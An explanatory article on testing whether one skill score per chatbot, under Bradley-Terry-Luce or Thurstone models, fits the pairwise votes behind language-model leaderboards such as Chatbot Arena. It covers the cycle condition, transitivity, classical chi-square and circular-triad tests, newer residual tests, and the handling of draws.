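# Testing whether one skill score per model fits pairwise votes, and what follows for language model rankings

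## What is being tested: one skill score per model

A chatbot leaderboard ranks large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several well-known leaderboards are based on votes, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Statisticians call such votes paired comparisons and have studied them for about a century, at first for chess players and for judgments in psychology. They usually rank competitors by giving each one a single score and assuming that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The most common version is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

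Ranking a hundred chatbots with one skill score each assumes that a hundred numbers can reproduce all 4,950 head-to-head win rates. If they cannot, the fitting program still prints a ranking, and it looks no different from a sound one. The assumption therefore needs a separate check, such as a goodness-of-fit test, which is a procedure for deciding whether data depart from a model by more than chance allows.

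### How votes become scores

One of the most cited leaderboards belongs to Arena, a company that began as the Chatbot Arena project of the research group LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site collects votes. A visitor types any question, and the site picks two chatbots and shows their answers side by side without their names. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 chatbots, or roughly 8,000 votes per chatbot. Arena's published rules (2026) now require at least 1,000 votes before a new chatbot enters the ranking.

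The votes fill a win matrix, a table that holds, for each pair of models, the share of votes that went to each side. This table requires no scores, but the operators add them when they want a single ranking. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, used Elo ratings for the first leaderboard. Elo is a system from chess that adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. In December 2023 the operators replaced Elo with the BTL model, and LMSYS reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the change gave more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

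A BTL fit takes all the votes together and finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method that goes by the name of maximum likelihood. At the solution each chatbot's predicted number of wins, added up over all its opponents, equals the number it actually won. No such equality holds pair by pair, and that is where misfit can hide. (The site draws some pairs more often than others, and Arena weights the votes to make up for it. When the model does not fit, those weights can change the ranking.)

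The published scores come with confidence intervals. In a sample run included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score of ten chatbots, 1124 points, with a 95% interval of 1118 to 1131. An earlier preview of the same model scores 1098, with an interval of 1082 to 1114. LMArena uses such intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the range from a chatbot's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval is above the chatbot's own, and the worst is one plus the number of rivals whose upper bound is above the chatbot's lower bound. The preview's rank spread is 2 to 6.

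A narrow interval does not show that the scores describe the votes well. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the BTL model assumes a particular form for the win rates, and they use a "sandwich" formula for the standard errors because it stays valid when that form is wrong. The interval is then for the best-fitting scores, which are the scores that maximum likelihood approaches with unlimited votes, whether or not the model is true. More votes will shrink the interval without reducing the misfit.

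### Score plus noise

The idea behind the model is older than BTL and goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Competitor i has a fixed score w_i, also called its latent skill. In any one comparison it performs at the level w_i + X_i, where X_i is random noise: the luck of the question, the luck of the particular answer, the taste of whoever happens to vote. The higher performance wins. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, start from this picture, with noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every competitor. Then

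P(i beats j) = P(w_i + X_i > w_j + X_j) = P(X_j − X_i < w_i − w_j) = F(w_i − w_j),

where F is the distribution function of the noise difference X_j − X_i. Any model of this shape is a generalized Thurstone model, and F is its choice function, the fixed increasing curve that turns a score difference into a win probability. Because the two noise terms have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, and so F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Equal scores give a 50% win rate.

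Normal noise gives the Thurstone model. If w is scaled so that the noise difference has variance one, F is the standard normal distribution function Φ, and i beats j with probability Φ(w_i − w_j).

The BTL model comes from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape whose distribution function is G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Write t for the score difference. The win probability is the integral of G(y + t)G′(y) over all y, and the substitution u = e^(−y) turns it into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−t))) over u from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−t)). So in the BTL model

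P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w_i − w_j))).

Solving for the score difference gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w_i − w_j. The left-hand side is the log-odds that i beats j, so the BTL model is equivalent to assuming that log-odds are differences of scores. Many papers write α_i for e^(w_i), which gives p = α_i/(α_i + α_j).

Leaderboards rarely print w itself. They multiply it by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant, which puts the scores on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of the arena's rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. If the BTL model holds, Carbon beats Argon 51.0% of the time and beats Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, 55.6% of the time. With margins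 this small, a misfit of two or three percentage points matters.

### What the scores rule out

Adding the same constant to every score changes no win rate, so n competitors have only n − 1 free score differences. They have n(n − 1)/2 win rates. Fang and colleagues point out that the model therefore has few parameters but cannot represent most possible win matrices. With two competitors, both counts are one, so the model can fit any win rate. With three or more, it predicts some win rates from the others.

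Suppose chatbot A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. These win rates correspond to odds of 1.5 and 2.33. Under BTL the odds multiply to 3.5, so A should beat C 77.8% of the time. The Thurstone model instead adds the corresponding normal quantiles, 0.253 and 0.524, and predicts Φ(0.778), or 78.2%. The two predictions are close here but differ proportionally more when one chatbot is much stronger. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A in 1.2% of comparisons under BTL and 0.5% under Thurstone.

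Now let the votes between A and C come out differently.

| Pair | Win rate of the first-named | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 0.405 | 70.4 |
| B against C | 70% | 0.847 | 147.2 |
| A against C | 65% | 0.619 | 107.5 |

No set of BTL scores fits this table, even though the win rates give a consistent order in which A beats B and C, and B beats C. By their win rates, A is 70 Elo points above B, and B is 147 above C. A should therefore be 218 points above C, but the direct votes between them give a gap of 108. BTL scores can fit any two of the three win rates, but not all three at once.

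The general rule is the cycle condition. Under BTL, the log-odds of each competitor beating the next must sum to zero around any closed loop, because every score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.405 + 0.847 − 0.619, or about 0.63, which is 110 Elo points. Conversely, if all loops sum to zero, one can set any competitor's score to zero and find the others by adding log-odds along a path, since all paths give the same answer. For another choice function, the inverse of F replaces the log-odds.

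Mixing two kinds of question can produce such a table even when voters are not erratic. Suppose half the questions are about programming, and on these A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 90%, and A beats C 98.5%, as BTL requires. The other half are about writing, where B and C are equals and A beats each of them 32% of the time, which also fits BTL perfectly. When the two halves are pooled, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and A beats C 65.3%, almost exactly as in the table above. Fang and colleagues list mixtures of BTL models like this one among the standard extensions, and describe them as notoriously difficult to analyse.

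### From weak to linear transitivity

The table shows that a consistent order is not the same as a fitting set of scores, and the literature has names for several stages in between. Each applies to three competitors where A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, and each sets a different condition on how often A beats C. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, gives the three classical definitions. Under weak stochastic transitivity, A must beat C at least half the time. Under the moderate form, A's win rate over C must be at least the smaller of the other two win rates, and under the strong form, at least the larger. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) has a slightly stricter moderate form, in which A's win rate over C must exceed the smaller rate unless all three are equal. Linear stochastic transitivity is the full score model, in which the other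 two win rates and F determine A's win rate over C exactly.

| Condition | Required rate of A over C, given 60% and 70% | Does 65% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 50% | yes |
| Moderate | at least 60% | yes |
| Strong | at least 70% | no |
| Linear, BTL curve | exactly 77.8% | no |
| Linear, Thurstone curve | exactly 78.2% | no |

Every score model satisfies the strong form. If A's score is at least B's and B's is at least C's, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps, so A's probability of beating C is at least as large as the other two win probabilities, because F is increasing. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out the hierarchy from narrowest to broadest: BTL and Thurstone, score models in general, the strong, moderate and weak forms, and win matrices that need not obey any rule.

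In the running example, A beats C 65% of the time, which is below 70%, so no generalized Thurstone model fits, whatever its curve. If A had beaten C 72% of the time, BTL and Thurstone would still both fail, but some other increasing curve would pass through all three points, and we could fairly attribute the failure to the choice of F.

A ranking in which every higher-placed competitor beats every lower-placed one requires at least weak transitivity. Rock, paper and scissors violate it. A test of weak transitivity therefore checks a different claim from a test of the BTL model, and a table like the one above passes the test of weak transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out a gap in the theory of earlier tests of this sort, which assumes that no true win rate is exactly one half. Leaderboards often come close to that case. In the November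 ranking, places seven to ten lie within two Elo points, and a two-point difference corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.3%.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong transitivity alone, without any formula for F, is enough to estimate the win matrix with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/n. An analyst who gives up the score model can therefore still estimate the matrix if strong transitivity holds. The moderate and weak forms leave the matrix too much freedom for meaningful estimation.

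### The linear part and the cyclic part

The size of a departure matters as well as its existence. To separate it out, Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, write any set of average preferences as the sum of a linear part, made up of score differences, and a cyclic part, made up of preferences that run in circles. They work mainly with outcomes that have a size, such as a points margin in basketball. For votes, one can use log-odds instead of average margins.

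In the running example, the loop sum of 0.634 divides equally over the three links, 0.211 each. Subtracting 0.211 from A over B and from B over C, and adding it to A over C, which runs against the direction of the loop, leaves log-odds of 0.194, 0.636 and 0.830. These are consistent, since the first two add up to the third, and they correspond to win rates of 54.8%, 65.4% and 69.6%. The rest is the cyclic part, a weak rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A has an edge over B, B over C and C over A. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add, and the cyclic part makes up about 11% of the total squared length.

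With K competitors, the linear part has K − 1 dimensions and the cyclic part has (K − 1)(K − 2)/2. Three competitors give two linear dimensions and one cyclic dimension. With a hundred competitors, there are 99 linear dimensions and 4,851 cyclic ones, and the BTL model sets all 4,851 cyclic components to zero.

### Presentation order

So far "A against B" and "B against A" have meant the same thing. They differ when the order records position, such as which football team plays at home or which chatbot's answer appears on the left. A score model cannot represent an effect of position, because F(−t) = 1 − F(t) implies that A has the same chance of winning in either position. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, treat the two orders separately and prove that the BTL model holds exactly when two conditions do. One is that A's win rate in "A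 against B" and B's win rate in "B against A" add up to 100%. If A wins 63% from the left and 57% from the right, B wins 43% from the left, and the sum is 106%. Pooling equal numbers of votes from each order gives A a 60% win rate, which hides the violation.

The other condition is equivalent to the cycle condition. It concerns a random walk in which a walker at one competitor picks an opponent at random and moves there with the probability that the opponent wins. BTL requires this walk to be reversible, which means that over a long time the walker moves between any two competitors equally often in each direction. A reversible walk also goes round any loop equally often in both directions. In the running example, a lap from A to B to C and back to A has probability proportional to 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.078, and a lap the other way has probability proportional to 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.147.

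Position effects do occur in votes on chatbots. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a coefficient for each bias to the BTL fit. This is sensible, but the model then has coefficients in addition to its one score per chatbot, and a test of the published scores has to include them.

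### Why the comparison graph needs loops

The cycle condition applies only to competitors who form a loop in the comparison graph, which has a point for each competitor and a link for each pair that has votes. A connected graph with no loops is a tree, and with n competitors it has exactly n − 1 links. There are then as many independent score differences as win rates, so the scores reproduce every win rate perfectly, whether or not the model is true. In the running example, without the votes between A and C, BTL fits the other two rates exactly but predicts 77.8% for that pair, whose real rate is 65%. Singh and Davidov prove that their test statistic is always zero on a tree.

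An evaluation that compares every chatbot only with one fixed reference can't detect misfit between scores and win rates, however many votes it collects. Its comparison graph is a star, which is a tree and so has no loops. It can still detect a position effect, since a single pair is enough for that. With n models, each link beyond the first n − 1 adds one independent loop and so one independent check.

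Singh and Davidov say their tests have power only if the compared pairs include a loop of three models whose log-odds don't add up to zero. Checking these trios is enough when every pair has been compared, because any longer loop breaks up into trios. In a sparse graph, the condition is too narrow. Four chatbots compared in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, contain no trio, but their four log-odds must still add up to zero if one score per model fits.

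Pairs without votes stay out of reach in any case. Whatever the test finds, it finds about the pairs that met.

### The null hypothesis and what it contains

The claim being tested, called the null hypothesis, is that there are scores w such that, for every pair of models that met and in either order of presentation, model i beats model j with probability F(w_i − w_j). The alternative is that no such scores exist. A test reduces the votes to one number, the test statistic, which grows with the distance between the recorded win rates and those that the fitted scores imply. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed beforehand, usually 5%.

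A test can reject a true model, which is a type I error, or fail to reject a false one, which is a type II error. The chosen significance level caps the probability of a type I error. Power is the probability of rejecting a false model, or one minus the probability of a type II error. It depends on the size of the misfit and the number of votes, so failing to reject a model on a small data set is weak evidence that the model fits.

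A rejection counts against the whole null hypothesis, which assumes that votes are independent as well as that each model has one score. Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like, and the 2024 data had 2.7 conversations per user on average. If someone always prefers the longer answer, all of that person's votes lean the same way. Win rates then vary more than they would with independent votes, and a test that assumes independence rejects the one-score model too often even when it is true. Arena removes voters with statistically anomalous patterns, which helps with the worst cases but leaves ordinary habits in place. Makur and Singh also assume in their 2024 paper that the choice of which pairs to compare does not depend on the results. The adaptive sampler that Chiang and colleagues describe breaks this assumption by design, because it uses the votes so far to pick the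 next pair.

The scores must also stay constant while the votes come in. By December 2023 LMSYS was already listing the March and June versions of GPT-4 as separate competitors, because a single entry would have mixed two different systems. The voters' questions can also change. Battles that start from an ordinary conversation bring longer and harder prompts and more programming, so an unchanged chatbot may win at a different rate in June than in February. Pooling votes from before and after such a change produces the same kind of misfit as pooling the programming and writing questions in the example above.

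The last two assumptions are that there is no order effect and that F is the particular curve chosen. The choice between the BTL and Thurstone curves is usually the hardest assumption to test. In the example with 60% and 70%, their predictions for A against C differ by 0.39 percentage points. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, it would take about 46,000 votes on that one pair for the difference to equal two standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would then detect it only about half the time. The arena of early 2024 had 8,000 votes per chatbot, spread over all its opponents. By the same calculation, the gap between 77.8% and the 65% in the table would take 42 votes.

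## Computing a classical test: chi-square, likelihood ratio and circular triads

The figure of 42 votes assumes that the other two win rates are known exactly. In practice, all three rates are estimated from the same votes, so a test must check whether any one set of scores fits all three closely enough. Statisticians had the main tools for this by 1954.

### Circular triads

The oldest method uses no scores. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, counted circular triads, which are trios where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each of n competitors meets every other once, and competitor i wins s_i times. Every trio that is not circular has exactly one member who beats the other two, and competitor i is that member in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 trios. The number of circular triads is therefore

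T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The largest possible T is n(n² − 4)/24 for even n and n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n, according to R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the manual page of a statistics package. Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of T to this maximum, so it is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

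In an example from the 1940 paper, a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. It chose meat and chocolate four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. That gives T = 20 − 15 = 5 circular triads out of a maximum of 8, and a coefficient of 0.375. Four of the five triads come from one odd choice, apple over meat, because the dog preferred meat to each of the other four foods and each of those to apple.

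Kendall's test compares the number of circular triads, T, with its average under random choice. Three coin flips produce a circular triad in two of the eight possible outcomes, so random choice among six foods gives 5 triads on average, the same number as the dog's choices gave. A count well below the average is evidence that the choices aren't random, but the claim that one score per competitor fits the data is much stronger. Bruss (2018) generalises the count to games with a winning margin, again to test whether all the players are equally skilful.

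With only one comparison per pair, the circular triad count T cannot test the BTL model. T depends only on the win totals, and Bradley (1982) points out in *Paired Comparisons* that these totals also contain all the information in the votes for estimating BTL scores. Two tournaments with the same totals therefore have the same fitted scores and the same T, even if their individual results differ.

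With many votes per pair, one can take the majority winner of each pair and count the circular triads among the majorities. In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 65%. These majorities give a consistent order, so the count doesn't detect the misfit, and more votes will not change that. Circular triads can also appear when the BTL model is true. If three chatbots are equally good and each pair has an odd number of votes, the majorities form a circle one time in four. We should therefore expect some circular triads by chance on a leaderboard with many nearly equal models.

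### Comparing recorded wins with fitted wins

Bradley's test, which dates from 1954, uses the win rates themselves. Its alternative hypothesis gives every pair a win rate of its own, unconnected to the others, and so fits any table of votes perfectly. The test measures how much worse the scores do. Following Bradley's restatement of 1982, the steps are these:

1. Add up the number of wins a_i of each competitor and the number of votes n_ij on each pair.
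2. Find the strengths α_i = e^(w_i) by maximum likelihood. Start with equal strengths, replace each α_i by a_i divided by the sum of n_ij/(α_i + α_j) over all opponents j, rescale the strengths so that they add up to one, and repeat. About ten rounds usually give four correct decimals.
3. Compute the expected wins of i over j, E_ij = n_ij α_i/(α_i + α_j).
4. Compare them with the recorded wins O_ij. Pearson's statistic is X² = Σ (O_ij − E_ij)²/E_ij, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is G² = 2 Σ O_ij ln(O_ij/E_ij). Both sums include the wins of i over j and those of j over i.
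5. Count the degrees of freedom, which are the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1).
6. Look up the probability that a chi-square variable with that many degrees of freedom is at least as large as the statistic. This is the p-value.

The test has one degree of freedom for each independent loop in the comparison graph. If every pair of n models has votes, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 1 for three models, 190 for 21 and 4,851 for a hundred. Each additional coefficient in the fit removes one degree of freedom. For example, three chatbots have six win rates if votes are recorded separately for the two orders of presentation. Fitting two free score differences and one coefficient for position leaves 3 degrees of freedom.

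Bradley illustrates the test with 372 judgments from a taste test of four variations of one product. The judges compared five of the six possible pairs, between 54 and 140 times each, which leaves 5 − 3 = 2 degrees of freedom. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2.02 and Pearson's is 2.00, for a p-value of about 0.36, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model. In Bradley's experience, the BTL model usually fits data on food and consumer products well. When it fails, one or more products often have a characteristic the others lack, which may sway the judges whenever such a product comes up.

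### The three-model table with 200 votes per pair

With 200 votes on each pair in the running example, A has 250 wins in all, B has 220 and C has 130. Maximum likelihood gives these results:

| Pair | Recorded wins of the first-named | Fitted win rate | Expected wins | Contribution to Pearson's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 120 | 55.2% | 110.4 | 1.86 |
| B against C | 140 | 65.2% | 130.4 | 2.02 |
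| A against C | 130 | 69.8% | 139.6 | 2.18 |

(The fitted rates differ slightly from those of the linear part in the previous section, which gave the three log-odds equal weight.)

Recorded and expected wins differ by 9.6 votes in every pairing. The gaps are equal in size because the fit reproduces each chatbot's total wins. If A wins 9.6 more votes against B than expected, it must win 9.6 fewer against C, and so on around the loop. A single number therefore describes the whole misfit, which is why there is one degree of freedom. Pearson's statistic and the likelihood-ratio statistic are both 6.06 to two decimals. The p-value is about 0.014, so a test at the 5% level rejects the BTL model.

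With 100 votes per pair and the same percentages, the fitted win rates stay the same, but Pearson's statistic halves to 3.03, the p-value rises to about 0.08, and the test no longer rejects. The model fits equally badly in both cases, but the test has less power with fewer votes. If the percentages in the table are the true win rates, the power is about 41% with 100 votes per pair, 50% with about 127, 69% with 200 and 80% with about 260. The 127 votes needed for an even chance of rejection are three times the earlier figure of 42, and they are needed on each of three pairs instead of just one, because the other two rates now have to be estimated as well.

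### Mosteller's test of the Thurstone model

Mosteller's *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951) had already given a test of this kind for the Thurstone model with equal noise for all competitors. A full minimum chi-square fit was too laborious to do by hand, so the method uses a simpler fit. The analyst turns each recorded win rate into a normal quantile, averages each competitor's quantiles to get its score, and converts the score differences back into fitted win rates. The analyst then converts each recorded and fitted rate p into an angle, arcsin √p in degrees, because the variance of a recorded rate's angle is close to 821/n almost regardless of the true win rate. Here n is the number of comparisons per pair, and 821 is a quarter of (180/π)², rounded. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between recorded and fitted angles, divided by 821/n, again with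 (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for k competitors.

On the running example with 200 votes per pair this gives about 6.2, against 6.06 for the BTL model.

Mosteller's example was the 1948 American League baseball season, in which each pair of the eight clubs played about 22 games. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, which chance alone would exceed between 80% and 90% of the time. Other baseball data also tended to fit too well, and Mosteller thought home advantage might be responsible. Suppose a club wins 75% of its home games and 25% of its away games against some opponent, and plays half of the n games in each place. Its overall win rate is 50%, but its number of wins has a variance of 3n/16, not the n/4 that the test assumes. This makes the statistic too small, so the test can miss a real misfit. Tossing a coin to decide the order of each comparison removes the problem,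 because every comparison then has the same overall win probability.

Mosteller also found that the test is sensitive to the failure that matters most here, in which the distance from A to C is not the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. But with three closely matched competitors and 48 comparisons per pair, having one win rate off by 12.5 percentage points raises the chance of rejection only from 5% to 16%. The test is very poor at detecting noise that is not normal, which Mosteller did not regard as a loss. It can also miss unequal noise, which is more of a problem. If one competitor performs more erratically than the rest, the statistic may not rise, and it probably will not if that competitor's score is near the average. The test could therefore miss a chatbot with an average score whose answers are sometimes brilliant and sometimes useless.

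Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, found that the errors in the recorded win rates are correlated when individuals differ in their preferences. Mosteller's test ignores this correlation and tends to accept a false model. When each judge compares every pair once, a judge who especially likes A raises A's results against all opponents together. A's fitted score absorbs most of that increase, and what is left varies less than the test assumes. Repeated votes by one person can have the opposite effect, as described earlier.

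### Few votes per pair, many competitors

The chi-square distribution is an approximation that treats each recorded win rate as a normal variable. This is reasonable for 200 votes at a 60% win rate, but not for a single vote. If a pair's fitted win rate is 98%, a single vote adds 0.02 to Pearson's statistic when the favourite wins and 49 when it loses. Bradley cites the statistician Otto Dykstra's warning that having few votes on some pairs can distort the statistic. Dykstra's remedy was to leave out such pairs and subtract one degree of freedom for each.

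That remedy does not help when nearly every pair has few votes. If a hundred chatbots are equally good, the BTL model is true, and one vote per pair gives 4,950 votes. The likelihood-ratio test compares its statistic with a chi-square distribution with 4,851 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 4,851 and a standard deviation of about 98. But each vote adds about 2 ln 2, or 1.39, to the statistic, which comes to nearly 6,800. That is some 19 standard deviations above the mean, so the test rejects the true model every time. Pearson's test, by contrast, can never reject when the fitted win rates are close to 50%, because each vote then adds about 1 to the statistic whichever side wins, and the total stays near 4,950.

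More votes per pair help, but a large number of competitors can undo the benefit. When two equally strong competitors have 20 votes between them, their pair adds about 1.027 on average to the likelihood-ratio statistic, instead of the 1 given by the large-sample approximation. This excess is harmless with three competitors. With a hundred, it adds up across all pairs to about 130, or 1.3 standard deviations of the statistic, and a test that should reject a true model 5% of the time rejects it more than a third of the time. Pearson's statistic doesn't have this bias in its mean, but its variance is wrong when pairs are lopsided. A pair with a 98% win rate and 20 votes contributes a variance of about 4.3 instead of 2. According to Makur and Singh, the drawback of the classical tests is that they rely on such large-sample approximations.

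Pairs with few votes can be pooled. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (Butler, 1997) orders the comparisons by fitted win probability and keeps a running total of the differences between recorded and expected wins. If the model holds, the total should stay near zero. In simulations, the approximate distributions of most statistics based on this total were good enough for practical use. Such a test is better suited to detecting a wrong choice function, for example when favourites win less often than predicted all along the scale, than to detecting loops, because an excess of wins on one pair cancels a deficit on another with a similar fitted probability.

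### Tests for margins instead of wins

For points margins, Singh and Davidov fit the scores by least squares, so that the score difference between two teams predicts their average margin. For each pair, they subtract the fitted score difference from the average margin, square the result and multiply it by the number of games the pair played. The sum over all pairs is their basic statistic, which is the counterpart, for margins, of Pearson's statistic.

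If the score model is true and the errors are normal, the statistic is distributed as a weighted sum of squared independent standard normal variables. For the basic statistic, every weight equals the error variance, so dividing by that variance gives a chi-square variable with the same degrees of freedom as in Bradley's test. Two variants count only the pairs with many games. Their weights are generally unequal, so their critical values are found by simulation. These values do not depend on the teams' true scores, so the simulation can use any scores.

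The variants are for schedules in which some pairs play many more games than others. In one simulation with 30 teams, 31 of the 435 pairs had 10 or 20 games each and the others had five at most. One trio among the well-covered pairs had a moderate cyclic part. The basic test, which also counts the hundreds of pairs with little but noise in them, detected it in 11% of runs. The variants, with thresholds of 10 and 20 games, detected it in 68% and 69%. However, the loop condition described earlier applies to the pairs that a variant keeps, and a high threshold can remove a pair needed to complete a cyclic trio.

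The comparison with Kendall and Babington Smith's method also used 30 teams, with 10 games on every pair and two overlapping cyclic trios. Counting circular triads detected the misfit in 7.8% of runs, barely above the 5% expected when the model is true. An improved count, which includes a trio when the sum of its average margins differs significantly from zero, detected it in 49.6%, and the basic residual test in 81.8%. Part of the residual test's lead over the original count arises because the original count ignores the size of every margin. Votes have no margins, and Singh and Davidov do not compare their test with Bradley's on votes, so the simulation supports residual tests over triad counts but does not rank the residual tests against each other.

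An analyst who knows which trios are cyclic can detect misfit more often with an F-test, the standard regression test for a few named coefficients, than with the residual test. When Singh and Davidov gave three trios a moderate cyclic part, the F-test had a power of 71% and the residual test 37%. But when the cycles were stronger, an F-test on the wrong trios had a power of only 35%, while the residual test had a power of 99.6%.

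The test's detection limit is probably the most important result for leaderboards. Singh and Davidov let the number of competitors K grow while the number of games per pair stays small by comparison. They prove that the test has power only if the total squared length of the cyclic part grows at least in proportion to K. If the individual cycles are bounded in size, the number of cyclic trios must also grow at least in proportion to K. The test adds up about K²/2 squared residuals, so its noise is of the order of K, which is too large for it to detect a small, fixed number of such cycles as K grows.

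The chi-square test for votes has the same problem. With 200 votes per pair, the misfit in the running example adds about 6 to Pearson's statistic on average. The test detects this misfit 69% of the time among three chatbots. If all the other chatbots fit perfectly, it detects the same misfit about 9% of the time among 21 chatbots and less than 6% of the time among a hundred, which is barely above the false alarm rate. A large leaderboard can therefore pass an overall test while a few of its chatbots fit badly, even with many votes on every pair.

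Singh and Davidov's answer is to test a small group of suspects. This works even with one game per pair, when there are no repeated games from which to estimate the noise, because the competitors outside the group supply that estimate. They simulated a case with six suspects and games on about half of the pairs, and the power was 55% with 30 competitors in all and still 42% with 200. The suspects must be known beforehand, though, and Singh and Davidov concede that finding them may be as hard as detecting the misfit. Their attempts to screen for suspects pair by pair had little power. (On real basketball margins they used the basic test, and it rejected the score model in all nine seasons.)

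Singh and Davidov propose extending the test to votes by replacing the average margin with the recorded win rate and the score difference with the BTL win probability. The squared gap between the two is weighted by the number of votes for each pair. Pearson's statistic does the same but also divides each squared gap by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted win rate, because a rate near 50% varies more by chance than one near 98%. Without that division, lopsided pairs count for less and the ordinary chi-square table does not apply. Preliminary numerical experiments suggested that the extension works in practice, but Singh and Davidov are not fully satisfied with it because it ignores that a vote has only two outcomes. They leave a more powerful test for the BTL model as an open problem.

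## Preparing the votes and setting the rejection threshold

Pearson's test starts from a table of wins, and so does a newer test by Makur and Singh. An arena's log also contains draws, votes against both answers and long runs of votes by one person, and how an analyst handles these can create misfit or hide it. The analyst should therefore set the rules for handling them before computing any statistic. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, 2026) found that dropping 0.003% of the votes can change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena, so even small exclusions can matter.

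The examples below use the statistic T from Makur and Singh's 2025 paper. It estimates the squared separation distance, which is the sum of squared gaps between the true win rates and the closest win rates that any set of scores can produce. To compute T, we fit scores ŵ to half of the votes and compare them with the other half:

T = Σ [(r_ij − F(ŵ_i − ŵ_j))² − r_ij(1 − r_ij)/(m_ij − 1)].

Here r_ij is i's win rate over j in the second half, and m_ij is the number of votes behind it. The sum covers every ordered pair with at least two such votes. The second term subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would produce if the votes were independent and each counted as 0 or 1.

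### Choosing what counts as a vote

Draws are the most common difficulty. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30–40% of the votes in three arena data sets are draws. Chatbot Arena records a draw as one win and one loss, which treats the two chatbots as equally good. But draws were almost as common between chatbots whose ratings were far apart as between those whose ratings were close, and only slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps. The question mattered more, with draws 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

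Counting draws as half-wins can make the votes deviate from BTL. Suppose 35% of the votes on every pair are draws and the decisive votes follow BTL exactly. If A beats B in 90% of decisive votes and B beats C in 90%, then A beats C in 98.8%. With draws as half-wins, these rates become 76%, 76% and 81.7%, but BTL predicts 90.9% for the third from the first two. The error is much smaller when the chatbots are closer in skill. Decisive rates of 60%, 70% and 77.8% become 56.5%, 63% and 68.1%, and BTL predicts 68.9% for the third.

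Counting draws as half-wins can also hide misfit, because it makes votes vary less than coin flips. For two equal chatbots with 35% draws, the variance of a vote falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and Pearson's statistic comes out about a third too small. The effect on T is worse, because the formula for T assumes that every vote is 0 or 1. With 20 chatbots and 100 votes per ordered pair in the second half of the data, the half-wins lower T by about 0.34. The normal cutoff at that size is about 0.15, so the test would almost never reject.

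Dropping draws avoids both problems but costs about a third of the votes. It also leaves easy questions under-represented. Tang and colleagues found that four rating systems predicted battles 0.5–3% better on average, in relative terms, when they ignored draws, which suggests that draws carry little information about skill. However, an analyst who wants to test a leaderboard's published scores must code draws as the leaderboard does, and must then include draws at the same rate in the simulations that set the cutoff. (Another option is a model that includes ties, like those of Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.)

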